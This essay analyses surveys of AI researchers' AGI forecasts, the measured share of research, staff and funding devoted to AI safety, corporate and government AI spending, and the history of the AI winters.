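In both cases the question was whether machines could do the work, even if no one had adopted them. The table shows the year by which the combined forecast gave each outcome a 50% chance.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
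| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 69-year gap between the two dates in 2023 is very odd. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task ought to be able to do every job, and the two dates should be close.

Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they point to some differences between the questions. Only the people asked about "every task" were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about "every occupation" first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that machines would take over last. It is harder to believe that machines will do everything after thinking about particular jobs. Grace and colleagues also suspect that some respondents imagined physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or thought about when employers would replace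 people, despite the instructions.

The form of the answer also affects the forecast. Half the respondents gave a year for each fixed probability, and the other half gave a probability for each fixed year. For "every task", the 50% point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second. Neither method is obviously better, so the published date of 2047 is a compromise between them.

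Details like these easily get lost when others repeat the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* discusses the 69-year gap but defines high-level machine intelligence as the ability to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. That definition comes from Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013, whose median respondent expected an even chance between 2040 and 2050. It is much easier to meet than "every task, better and more cheaply". Someone who combined the old definition with the new date would think that researchers were much more pessimistic about AI than they are.

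Changes over time are more informative than the dates themselves, if the wording stays the same. The forecast for "every task" moved by one year between 2016 and 2022 and by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but respondents from the new ones held similar views to the rest, so the change in sample is unlikely to explain the shift. Researchers probably changed their minds between the two surveys, a period in which ChatGPT came out.

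Researchers' forecasts haven't always moved in the same direction. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues resurveyed people who had answered the 2016 survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the group's combined forecast for general AI had moved from 2062 to 2076. Yet the 2019 respondents expected many individual milestones sooner than respondents had in 2016. They gave AI an even chance of writing a bestselling novel by 2034, compared with 2059 in the earlier forecast. Faster progress on particular tasks evidently did not convince them that general AI was closer.

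The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a newer forecast, from spring 2026. The panel includes industry leaders, economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, so this isn't strictly a survey of AI researchers. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed and, if that happened, expected it in 2050.

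The "if" makes the date look earlier than it is. An expert who held the median view would give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050, which is half of 80%. Based on the panel's other figures, that expert would put the chance at 50% by the late 2050s.

That is about ten years later than the "every task" forecast from 2023, even though the definition excludes plumbing and surgery and the panel had seen two and a half more years of rapid progress. The later date doesn't show that researchers have become more sceptical, because the panel contains different people and was predicting when it would agree that the technology had arrived, which could be some time after it actually did.

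The panel may also be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task an AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measuring length by the time a human expert needs. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. Before the survey closed in May, with more than seven months of the year left, a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. This suggests the forecast was too low, although one benchmark is weak evidence about AGI.

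### Doubting the method and doubting the goal

Critics of the AI companies often cite a different survey, in which 76% of researchers doubted that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. It was part of the 2025 report by AAAI, which invited its whole community to answer questions on 17 topics. Of the 475 people who responded, about two thirds were academics, a fifth were students and just over half were in North America.

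The 76% may be based on fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% those on robots and other AI with a body. Almost certainly 160 people answered the questions on ethics and safety, since nearly all the percentages there are exact multiples of 1/160. If between 31% and 55% answered the AGI questions, the 76% describes about 150 to 260 people. That is enough to show a clear majority among those who answered. It is harder to judge whether they resemble the field, since people with a settled opinion on AGI were probably the most likely to choose the topic.

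Many researchers who doubt that neural networks alone will lead to AGI seem to have another route in mind and have not given up on it. According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025), 84% of respondents thought neural networks alone would not be enough. In the section on reasoning, about 62% estimated that a system with human-level reasoning would need to be at least half symbolic, meaning built on explicit rules and logic.

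Researchers can doubt the current approach to AI without doubting that very capable AI is possible. TechSpot quotes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who contributed to the report, criticizing "the vast investments in scaling". But Russell is also among the best-known people to warn that very capable AI could be disastrous, which suggests he thinks it is possible. In the report's chapter on robots and other physical systems, chapter chair Alan Mackworth similarly argues that a system cannot learn to act in the world by passively reading text or watching video, yet he sees "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to physical agents with human-level performance or better.

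In the same survey, 77% of respondents chose designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* takes this as a sign that the field doesn't agree on AGI as its main goal. That is probably right, but someone could want both to build AGI and to keep its risks acceptable, so the choice mostly separates people who put caution first from people who don't.

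The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* also reports that 70% opposed a halt to AGI research until its developers have safety mechanisms in place. This is poor evidence of enthusiasm for the research, because they may instead consider AGI a fantasy and see no point in banning it. RTInsights adds that some thought a halt would be impossible to enforce.

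The forecasts are a better guide to whether researchers dismiss the goal, because they cover general AI by any method. In 2006, 41% of the voters at AI@50 said "never". In 2023 the combined forecast gave an even chance of general AI by 2047 or 2116, depending on the wording, and in 2026 the median expert thought AGI more likely than not this century. Different people answered different questions, but that can't explain all of such a large change. Some researchers still think AGI is impossible or that the idea makes no sense, but they no longer appear to represent most of the field.

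The 76% figure may also be going out of date, because what counts as "current approaches" keeps changing. The respondents answered by early 2025. Poo describes the rest of that year as a time of unprecedented development, with language models that could reason and AI agents that carried out tasks. We can't tell from the survey whether someone who doubted in 2024 that bigger chatbots would become AGI would also doubt it of these newer systems.

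### Whether safety research deserves more priority

Researchers seem to think AI safety research is neglected. Grace and colleagues asked them how much society should prioritise it compared with now. The share answering "more" or "much more" was 49% in 2016, 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The first two figures come from small groups of 167 and 263 people, and the last from 1,329.

The question defined safety research broadly, as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than improving its abilities. The examples ranged from long-term existential risks to policy research on how the public could benefit from AI. Grace and colleagues gave half of the 2023 respondents an extra example about bias in AI models, which made no significant difference. The 70% therefore supported safety research in this broad sense, and it is unknown how many of them wanted more research on human extinction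 in particular.

Respondents could also say "more" without considering a trade-off, because the question did not mention any other research that would have to shrink. They also had to judge how much safety research already existed. By 2026, safety's share of papers at the three largest machine learning conferences had risen to 8.3%, and some respondents who wanted more in 2023 may think they now have it.

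In the AAAI survey, about 58% of those who answered the questions on ethics and safety cited a lack of resources for research on AI ethics, and 72% favoured technical research as a way to make AI safer. One complained that their students graduate and "do exactly the opposite of what the world needs right now". These respondents had chosen to answer those questions, so they probably cared about ethics and safety more than most.

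None of this shows which research a funder should pay for, but more recent surveys have tried to find out. In *Expert Survey*, researchers rated 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security by importance and likelihood of success. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts which risks should take priority.

One question in the AI Impacts surveys requires respondents to compare a safety problem with other problems in AI. Grace and colleagues summarised Russell's argument that an advanced AI would carry out a request literally, even if the wording doesn't capture what people want. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than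 those other problems. So a majority can want society to do more about safety while few see a special reason to work on its best-known problem now. Some may think the work will be easier once there are more advanced systems to study, and others may prefer that somebody else do it.

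## How much research is about AI safety

The best-known estimate is that AI safety makes up 2% of AI research. It comes from ETO, an observatory at Georgetown's CSET, and covers 2017 to 2022, mostly before ChatGPT's release. By 2026, safety accounted for 8.3% of papers at leading machine learning conferences. The two figures also use different definitions and count different kinds of papers, but the difference in years matters most.

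### Where the 2% comes from

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counts about 30,000 safety articles from those six years. That is 2.5% of the 1.2 million AI articles ETO counts for the same period, so the 2% figure is rough. Semafor, which got ETO's results first, reported in April 2024 that safety made up 5% of AI papers by American authors and 1% of those from China.

The field has no agreed definition of safety, so ETO wrote its own, which covers research on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in the real world. That includes research on systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend, but also on gender bias, programs that explain their decisions, and image recognition that fails on noisy pictures. The ten companies with the most safety articles in ETO's data therefore include the German engineering company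 Robert Bosch but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

In other ways the definition is quite narrow. It leaves out most research on public policy and any research on harm that AI causes only indirectly, so an article on how AI might eventually destabilise governments doesn't count. An argument that one ethical theory is better than another doesn't count either, although a method for making an AI system follow that theory does.

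To find the articles, CSET staff labelled a sample by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules based on keywords and other clues, and kept those with a precision of at least 74% on part of the sample. It used these rules to label a larger set of articles, trained a classifier on that set, and ran the classifier on all the English-language AI articles in its catalogue. The 74% applies to the individual rules, and the classifier's precision could be higher or lower. If the classifier found 80% of the safety articles and wrongly selected 1% of the others, a measured share of 2% would mean a true share of about 1.3%.

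The classifier used the year of publication as one of its inputs. If it learned that newer articles are more likely to be about safety, some of the growth the study found would come from the method.

ETO reports that AI safety research grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022, while AI research as a whole grew by 121%. Safety's share of AI research therefore nearly doubled (4.15 ÷ 2.21 ≈ 1.9), an increase that a six-year average doesn't show. ETO's next count, *Still a drop in the bucket*, found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023 and again put the share at about 2%.

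ETO's newest data cover 2019 to 2024. They include 11,829 AI safety articles with an American author, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. The number of articles with a Chinese author grew by 365% over the period, compared with 66% for those with an American author.

In the count for 2018 to 2023, American authors had 30% of 45,000 articles, or about 13,500. The newest count drops 2018 and adds 2024, a year with much more research, yet its American total is lower. This doesn't show that American safety research is declining, because ETO probably changed its records or its classifier, or more articles now lack information about the authors' countries.

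Semafor also pointed out that CSET had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work that might like the field to look neglected. But ETO chose a broad definition, which makes the field look bigger and therefore less neglected.

### What the leading conferences accept

The most detailed recent count covers 55,794 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The safety class centres on the most advanced systems and on misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Each safety paper also got one of 17 topics and a score on a seven-point scale for how central safety was to it.

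| Year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. This probably makes little difference to the share of papers about safety, which is similar at all three conferences, but the number of safety papers for the full year should be well above 999.

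The number of safety papers grew more than a hundredfold, and their share grew about 25-fold. The 25-fold figure is uncertain because it depends on nine papers from 2019. If the classifier wrongly counted three of those nine, and wrongly counted the same proportion of all papers in 2026, the share would actually have grown about 37-fold. If it instead missed nine early papers because they used older vocabulary, the share would have grown only about 12-fold.

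The size of the field today is much more certain. The classifier selected only nine of 2,701 papers in 2019, so its rate of false positives that year can't have been much above 0.3%. The same rate in 2026 would produce fewer than 40 false positives among the 999. This reasoning applies to random errors, but not to disagreements about which topics count as safety. The people who ran the count call the boundary with explainability, fairness and work on false statements by chatbots "inherently fuzzy", and many more papers may be near that boundary now that most researchers use language models. Even if a fifth of the 999 papers weren't about safety, safety's share would be about 6.7%.

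The largest topic is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers. Training models to do what people intend is second (457), followed by making models resist inputs designed to fool them (298) and red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses (286). Resistance to inputs designed to fool models was the largest topic from 2020 until interpretability overtook it in 2023. Tests for dangerous capabilities and studies of models that scheme or deceive barely existed in the early years.

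Some topics that safety advocates discuss often are still nearly absent from the count. It includes nine papers in eight years on control, which aims to make a model safe to use even if it is trying to cause harm, and five on "model organisms", models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study them. But a lot of safety research appears only in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts, which the count excludes. The count is therefore better evidence of how far safety has spread into mainstream machine learning than of the safety field's total output.

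Most of the growth came from people outside the dedicated safety organisations. A separate search of the full texts checked author affiliations and acknowledgements for links to a list of such organisations, training programmes and funders. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a link, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text was available, or about 16%. The search missed any organisation not on the list and an estimated 10% of affiliations, but correcting for the missed affiliations would raise the share by only one or two percentage points.

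Company researchers often co-author safety papers that others lead. Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 of the safety papers but led only 42. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, led 48, more than any company. Among charitable funders, Open Philanthropy was acknowledged most often, in 120 papers, compared with 10 for the next funder.

### Why the two counts differ

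ETO's definition is broader, so it should give a higher share, and it does when the years are roughly the same. From 2019 to 2022, the three conferences accepted 16,042 papers, of which 114 (0.7%) were safety papers, compared with ETO's 2% for 2017 to 2022. The conference share exceeded ETO's only in 2024, which neither of ETO's published shares covers.

The choice of papers also affects the measured share. ETO's catalogue includes journals and minor conferences worldwide, where a typical AI paper might apply an established method to crop yields or traffic. The three big conferences publish much of the research on language models, which a lot of recent safety research has been about. The 8.3% therefore doesn't represent AI research as a whole. If ETO's classifier covered 2026, its share might well be above 2%, but it wouldn't necessarily reach 8%.

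The definition of AI safety alone can change its share of research by a factor of ten or more. Of the 2,328 conference safety papers, 347 are about supervising systems whose work people can't easily check, testing for dangerous capabilities, monitoring, scheming and deception, control, model organisms, or the theory of how artificial agents behave. Someone worried mainly about losing control of advanced AI might count only these, which are 15% of the total. If the mix was the same in 2025, this narrower count reduces safety's share that year from 6.1% to 0.9%. The lower figure may be a slight underestimate, because several of these topics are new and growing.

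*Brainrot* used a broader definition and put safety at about 12% of papers in 2025, although it examined a somewhat different set of conferences. Depending on the definition, safety was about 1%, 6% or 12% of research at leading conferences that year. The definition that gives 1% leaves out interpretability and training for alignment, which many researchers regard as their best hope of keeping advanced AI under control, so it is probably too strict even for someone who cares only about catastrophes.

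### What the companies publish

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney and Guest (2024) looked for every paper on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80, fewer than three a month from the three companies combined. None was about model organisms, risks from AI systems interacting with one another, or designing systems to be safe from the start. DeepMind had published on interactions between AI systems, but not specifically on making those interactions safe.

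In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They used a language model to help classify the papers and identified 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. This research made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', with credit for each paper divided among its authors' institutions.

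These shares are higher than those at the conferences, partly because Strauss and colleagues included research on policy and on the reliability of products in use. Google DeepMind accounts for most of the company papers (969 of 1,527, after credit is divided), while OpenAI has 64 and Anthropic 62.

The 16% figure probably overstates how much of their effort companies put into safety, because competition gives them less reason to withhold safety results than new ways of making models more capable. But they may also withhold safety research that makes their products look bad.

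*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) tried to compare the companies over time, and shows how easily publication habits can distort such a comparison. It used 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index. A language model judged from the titles alone whether each post or paper was about safety. The share about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three.

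The fall at Anthropic may not be real. A reader pointed out to Finke that the company puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment blog, which the analysis had missed. Finke also suggested that Anthropic's product teams may have started posting more. DeepMind's share looks low partly because the company publishes so much on the natural sciences. Another reader argued that outsiders can't answer the question at all, because what matters is the share of work on the most advanced language models, and companies publish little of that work. The argument seems right for comparisons between companies.

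Strauss and colleagues were more interested in which kinds of safety research are missing. They argue that companies concentrate on training and testing models before release and pay little attention to what happens when millions of people use them. They found that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with areas they considered high-risk, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. After dividing credit, they counted only six company papers on how AI influences people's behaviour, and none on addiction or on users who form relationships with chatbots.

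The 4% is a rough estimate because Strauss and colleagues found these papers by searching titles and abstracts for particular words. The terms for medicine were "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the search could miss a paper about chatbots that give patients bad advice. It also picked up papers unrelated to safety. They classified only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers it found as safety research. Still, the estimate would have to be very wrong for these papers to be a major part of the companies' published work.

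They blame the gap partly on commercial incentives, since a company that publishes evidence of harm from its product may help people sue it, and partly on a preoccupation with existential risk. Universities don't have to fear those lawsuits, but they lack the companies' records of how people use the products. Their share is only slightly higher, which suggests that removing the commercial incentive makes only a small difference and that lack of data is a large part of the problem.

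### How many people work on it

The headcount of 1,100 that 80,000 Hours considers too low comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025). McAleese listed the organisations he could find and estimated how many full-time equivalents each had working on safety. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical matters. For 2022, he estimated 300 in technical research and 100 in non-technical work.

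McAleese looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and made what he calls "an intuitive guess". For example, he estimated that Anthropic had 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. A reader thought DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people. McAleese accepts that he may have underestimated the companies' numbers, especially if many of their employees work on safety only some of the time.

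A different problem with the non-technical total is that it includes organisations with quite different aims. Its largest entry is the European AI Office, with 50 people. It also includes 15 people at the AI Now Institute, which thinks AGI gets too much attention and would probably object to being counted as working on AGI risks.

McAleese found that technical staff grew by 21% a year, but he assumed that every organisation had always been its present size. He therefore counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind from its founding in 2010. This overstates the early numbers and understates growth. One reader who was around the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI, while his model gives about 50.

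Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years were higher than in his previous version, possibly because he had since found researchers he had missed. The reader suggested that if the present count misses people in the same way, the true number could be 50% to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. But part of the upward revision came from the new assumption about organisations' sizes, so this correction may be too large.

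A staff count published in March gives much higher numbers for the companies. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the Bloomberg column about the transatlantic flight, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI reportedly had about 200 of them and xAI two or three.

McAleese counted only 25 people at OpenAI six months earlier, including those who worked on governance. The company can't have added 175 safety staff in six months without anyone noticing, so the two counts almost certainly define safety work differently. Olson's count may include people who filter harmful content or investigate abuse by users, but Mentat notes that she doesn't explain her method. The 3.4% is also a share of all employees, including lawyers and salespeople, so it would be higher as a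 share of researchers.

These numbers all leave out most of the people who write safety papers, such as a professor who publishes one paper on interpretability and four on other subjects. People outside safety organisations wrote most of the safety papers in the 2026 conference count. The 80,000 Hours estimate of a few thousand is plausible for people who concentrate on the most serious risks. The number who do some safety research each year must be larger, but nobody seems to have counted them.

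### Fast growth from a small base

There is a good case that researchers no longer neglect AI safety. The field's share of papers at the leading conferences rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 8.3% in 2026. Researchers with no link to the safety organisations wrote most of the new papers, which suggests that interest no longer depends on a few committed funders. Other scientists also use the work. The average safety article in ETO's count for 2018 to 2023 had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article.

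The researchers who counted the conference papers conclude from this that money and effort should now go towards making safety research better and more varied, not only towards producing more of it. Semafor went further, suggesting that even 30,000 papers by 2022 was a lot for such a young technology, and asked how many papers anyone had written on car safety before the Model T. The comparison has some force, but many of ETO's 30,000 papers are about ordinary reliability, which is closer to research on better brakes than to research on whether cars should exist.

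The case that safety is still neglected rests on how small it is compared with the rest of AI. Between 2019 and 2025, the yearly number of safety papers at the three conferences rose by 735, while the number of other papers rose by 8,813, or about twelve for every additional safety paper. This happened even though safety's share of papers was rising quickly.

If one good method can make many different systems safe, the number of safety papers matters more than their share, and the growth in that number is encouraging. But if each new kind of system brings its own dangers, safety research has to grow as fast as the rest of AI research. Many of the other papers apply existing methods to new problems or explain why those methods work, so not all of them make AI more dangerous.

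Staff numbers are less encouraging than paper counts. One of McAleese's readers estimated that the number of people working on more capable AI grew by 30% to 40% a year, compared with McAleese's estimate of 21% for technical safety staff. If both estimates are right, safety specialists became a smaller share of the AI workforce in the same years that safety's share of papers rose. Both trends are possible at once because so many of the new safety papers come from people who work mainly on other things. However, McAleese's method understates past growth, so the gap in growth rates is probably smaller and may not exist.

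Those newcomers have also chosen some topics much more than others. Interpretability has nearly twice as many conference papers as supervision, dangerous capabilities, deception and related subjects combined, which have 347. Interpretability appeals to anyone curious about how neural networks work, even if they don't worry about safety, but few people would study how to contain a hostile AI system unless they took the danger seriously. Growth that depends on such newcomers may therefore add little research on the topics that the most worried people consider urgent.

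## Counting the money

In 2025, companies and investors put roughly $400 to $600 into AI for every dollar that went to AI safety. By that comparison, safety does look like the "rounding error" Olson described. But much of the investment paid for takeovers, data centres and ordinary business costs, so it is a poor guide to what researchers work on. Safety's share of AI research spending was probably between 1% and 5%.

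### What the biggest totals include

Corporate investment in AI reached $581.7 billion in 2025, about forty times the 2013 figure. Stanford HAI takes these figures from Quid, a data company that adds up four kinds of deal: private investment such as venture capital, mergers and acquisitions, purchases of minority stakes, and sales of shares to the public. Private investment came to $344.7 billion, and startups can spend most of that on their work. Mergers and acquisitions came to $214.4 billion, or 37% of the total, which went mainly to the owners of the acquired companies. A high sale price shows that the buyer values a startup's technology, but it doesn't pay for any research.

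Private investment doesn't measure research either. Stanford HAI divides it into 25 areas. The largest, at $143.2 billion, combines AI infrastructure, models, research and governance, so it can include both a data centre and a laboratory. A few huge deals also dominate the total. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round equals about 12% of the year's private investment.

Investment can also fall while research grows, so investment alone can be a misleading measure of the attention AI receives. Corporate investment in AI fell by 44% between 2021 and 2023, from $360.7 billion to $201 billion. Yet the number of AI papers grew by about a fifth in 2023, and ChatGPT came out in the middle of the slump.

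Spending on data centres is even larger. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital goods, which are long-lasting things such as buildings, chips and power equipment. That was 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in all of 2026, nearly three times what they spent in 2024. A July estimate reported in EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) was higher, at close to $800 billion, because it also included certain leases and customers' prepayments.

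Capital spending mostly reflects how much demand companies expect. It includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and companies may use the same chip to train an experimental model one week and serve customers the next. Stanford HAI's figures for computing costs are a closer measure of research spending. OpenAI spent about $16.3 billion on computing in 2025 and Anthropic $6.8 billion. About half of OpenAI's spending and 60% of Anthropic's went to research and development, and the rest to running models for users. Together, the two companies spent roughly $12 billion on computing for research and development, not including salaries.

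Older technology companies publish their research budgets but don't separate out AI. Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta together reported spending about $93 billion on research and development in 2024, a total that covers phones, maps and headsets as well as AI.

Grants from governments and charities are the clearest sign of attention to research, because the funder has to choose a subject and usually names it. But they are so small next to the other totals that they barely change the overall sum.

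### Counting the same dollar twice

Adding these totals together would also count some money more than once. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company. The AI company spends $8 billion of it renting computers from a cloud provider, which spends $6 billion of that on the chipmaker's chips. The $10 billion counts as investment, the $8 billion as computing costs and the $6 billion as capital spending. The total is $24 billion, although the chipmaker put in only $10 billion and got $6 billion of it back.

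Real deals are often similar. Amazon and Google both own part of Anthropic and rent computers to it. OpenAI has agreed to pay the cloud provider Oracle $300 billion over five years from 2027, or about $60 billion a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $25 billion in early 2026, so unless sales grow very quickly, much of the money will have to come from investors or lenders. That money could then be counted once as investment in OpenAI and again as Oracle's spending on data centres.

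The chips and buildings in such deals are real, and it isn't improper to pay a supplier who is also a shareholder. But an estimate of total spending should count the money at only one point in the chain, and it should exclude announcements. When OpenAI and its partners launched the Stargate project in January 2025, for example, they planned to invest "between $100 billion and $500 billion" by 2029, a range too wide to be much use as an estimate.

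### What governments spend

Public spending on AI research is hard to measure because it rarely has its own line in budgets. According to the American think tank SCSP (2024), the United States has no standardised, timely and accurate reporting of what Congress approves for AI research. Civilian agencies have requested roughly $3 billion a year in recent budgets. That figure excludes military research, which is harder to trace.

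The European Commission has aimed to put about €1 billion a year into AI through its research and digital programmes. In 2025 it also promised to "mobilise" €200 billion for AI, but most of that was supposed to come from companies, so it belongs with private investment.

A single fund can mix public and private money. The British government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) describes it as a pooled fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the charity Schmidt Sciences. Counting all of it as British public spending would overstate what taxpayers contribute.

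China's investment is the hardest to count. Its private investment in AI was only $12.4 billion in 2025, compared with $285.9 billion in the United States, but the Chinese state also invests through guidance funds, which are meant to earn a return as well as serve government priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. This averages under $8 billion a year, although the recent figure is probably higher. Even if the funds now invest $20 billion a year, China's combined total would be about a ninth of American private investment. The funds buy shares in companies, so they too are a poor measure of research.

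### The AI winters

People often cite the AI winters as times when funders neglected the field. An archived Wikipedia article, *AI winter*, dates the two main ones to 1974–80 and 1987–93. The surviving budget figures are incomplete, but they are stronger evidence for the later winter than for the earlier one.

The British cuts followed a critical report that the Science Research Council commissioned from the mathematician James Lighthill and published in 1973. AI had no budget of its own in Britain. According to an overview that accompanies the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973), the council funded AI research as part of computer science, and researchers at Edinburgh were pressing for an expensive American computer.

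Lighthill charged £491.40 for 39 days' work on the report. The council seems to have known roughly what answer it wanted. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) mentions the council's worries about cost, and Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council steered the supposedly independent report from the start. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, writing that the council wanted to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in the country.

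Historians rarput a sum on what British researchers lost, perhaps because the money was never separate from other funding. Support returned in the early 1980s. Two reviewers recommended in 1982 that Edinburgh should get a "significant upgrading of its staff and facilities", and the government soon launched the Alvey project, a large programme of computing research. Lighthill thought little damage had been done, and told the council that AI at Edinburgh had flourished because of the changes that followed his report.

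In the United States, most of the money came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). From 1969, the Mansfield Amendment required military research to have a direct military use. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), DARPA began to demand more reports and more tangible results from AI researchers, but its payments to the three leading universities, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford, "did not cease or even diminish much".

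The American cuts fell on particular projects instead. DARPA spent $3 million a year for five years on programs to understand speech. It had intended to continue for another five, but stopped after a dispute over whether the programs had met their goals. It also moved money out of robotics, which hurt SRI, a Californian institute that specialised in it. Money for machine translation had already dried up after a damning official report in 1966.

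Haigh argues that the AI winter of the 1970s never happened. The main professional group for AI researchers had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out and 3,500 by mid-1978, and it grew much faster than the computing society it belonged to. Joining a society costs far less than running a laboratory, so membership is weak evidence about funding. But a field whose main professional group nearly tripled in five years wasn't short of attention, even if its most famous laboratories struggled.

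The boom of the 1980s is much better documented. Japan had announced an ambitious AI programme, and American researchers warned that the United States would fall behind without massive public investment. DARPA responded in 1983 with Strategic Computing, a plan to spend $1 billion over ten years. The National Research Council's figures, in millions of dollars, show how quickly American federal spending on AI research grew.

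| Year | Basic research, DARPA | Basic research, other agencies | Applied research, all agencies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 21.6 | 22.5 | 61.5 | 105.6 |
| 1985 | 34.1 | 29 | 94 | 157.1 |
| 1986 | 41 | 40.5 | 170.5 | 252 |
| 1987 | 44 | 41.5 | 171.5 | 257 |
| 1988 | 36 | 50 | 188 | 274 |

DARPA's spending on basic research fell by 18% in 1988, but other agencies made up the difference. Total federal funding was therefore still rising a year after many people say the second AI winter began.

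Figures for the following years are sparse. Kube-Dojo's *The Second AI Winter*, an online history, reports that DARPA cut its funding for expert systems from $5.2 million to $3 million around 1989. These programs, which applied rules collected from human specialists, were the most fashionable kind of AI at the time. Kube-Dojo also puts DARPA's AI and robotics budgets below $31 million by 1989–90. If this covers roughly the same work as DARPA's basic research in the table, funding for that work had fallen about 30% since 1987. The National Research Council reports a later fall of 37%, from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996, in a DARPA budget that covered basic AI research and other computing.

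These are serious cuts, but DARPA still spent as much on Strategic Computing as it had planned, over $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, according to War on the Rocks. The agency shifted the programme towards faster computers for scientific calculation, and in 1987 it abandoned the programme's flagship project, a self-driving land vehicle.

Private companies pulled back more sharply. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, describes how firms bought expert systems to save on human experts, then found that they needed new experts to maintain them. By 1989 the computer maker DEC, whose systems were the most widely publicised success, had 59 technical staff looking after them, which few other companies could afford. Makers of specialised AI computers also failed once ordinary workstations became good enough.

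Haigh says a two-decade slump followed, ending when neural networks revived in the 2010s. By 2010 English-language books mentioned AI less than a third as often as at the peak. But some of the research had continued under the name "machine learning" or "pattern recognition", and South Korean funding for AI rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. The number of AI-related patents granted in the United States also grew, from about 100 in 1985 to over 900 in 1996, although looser rules on patenting algorithms explain part of the increase.

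So funders did not neglect AI as a whole in the 1970s. British funders may have neglected it compared with American ones, although the council had examined the field and decided against it, which is different from overlooking it. The case for neglect is stronger in the 1990s, when basic research lost funding just as the commercial market collapsed.

Neural networks are the strongest candidate for real neglect, because almost all of today's leading AI systems use them. But AI researchers ignored them as much as funders did. A popular 1983 textbook dismissed them in two sentences. More money might not have helped much, since the computers of the time were far too slow to train anything like a modern network.

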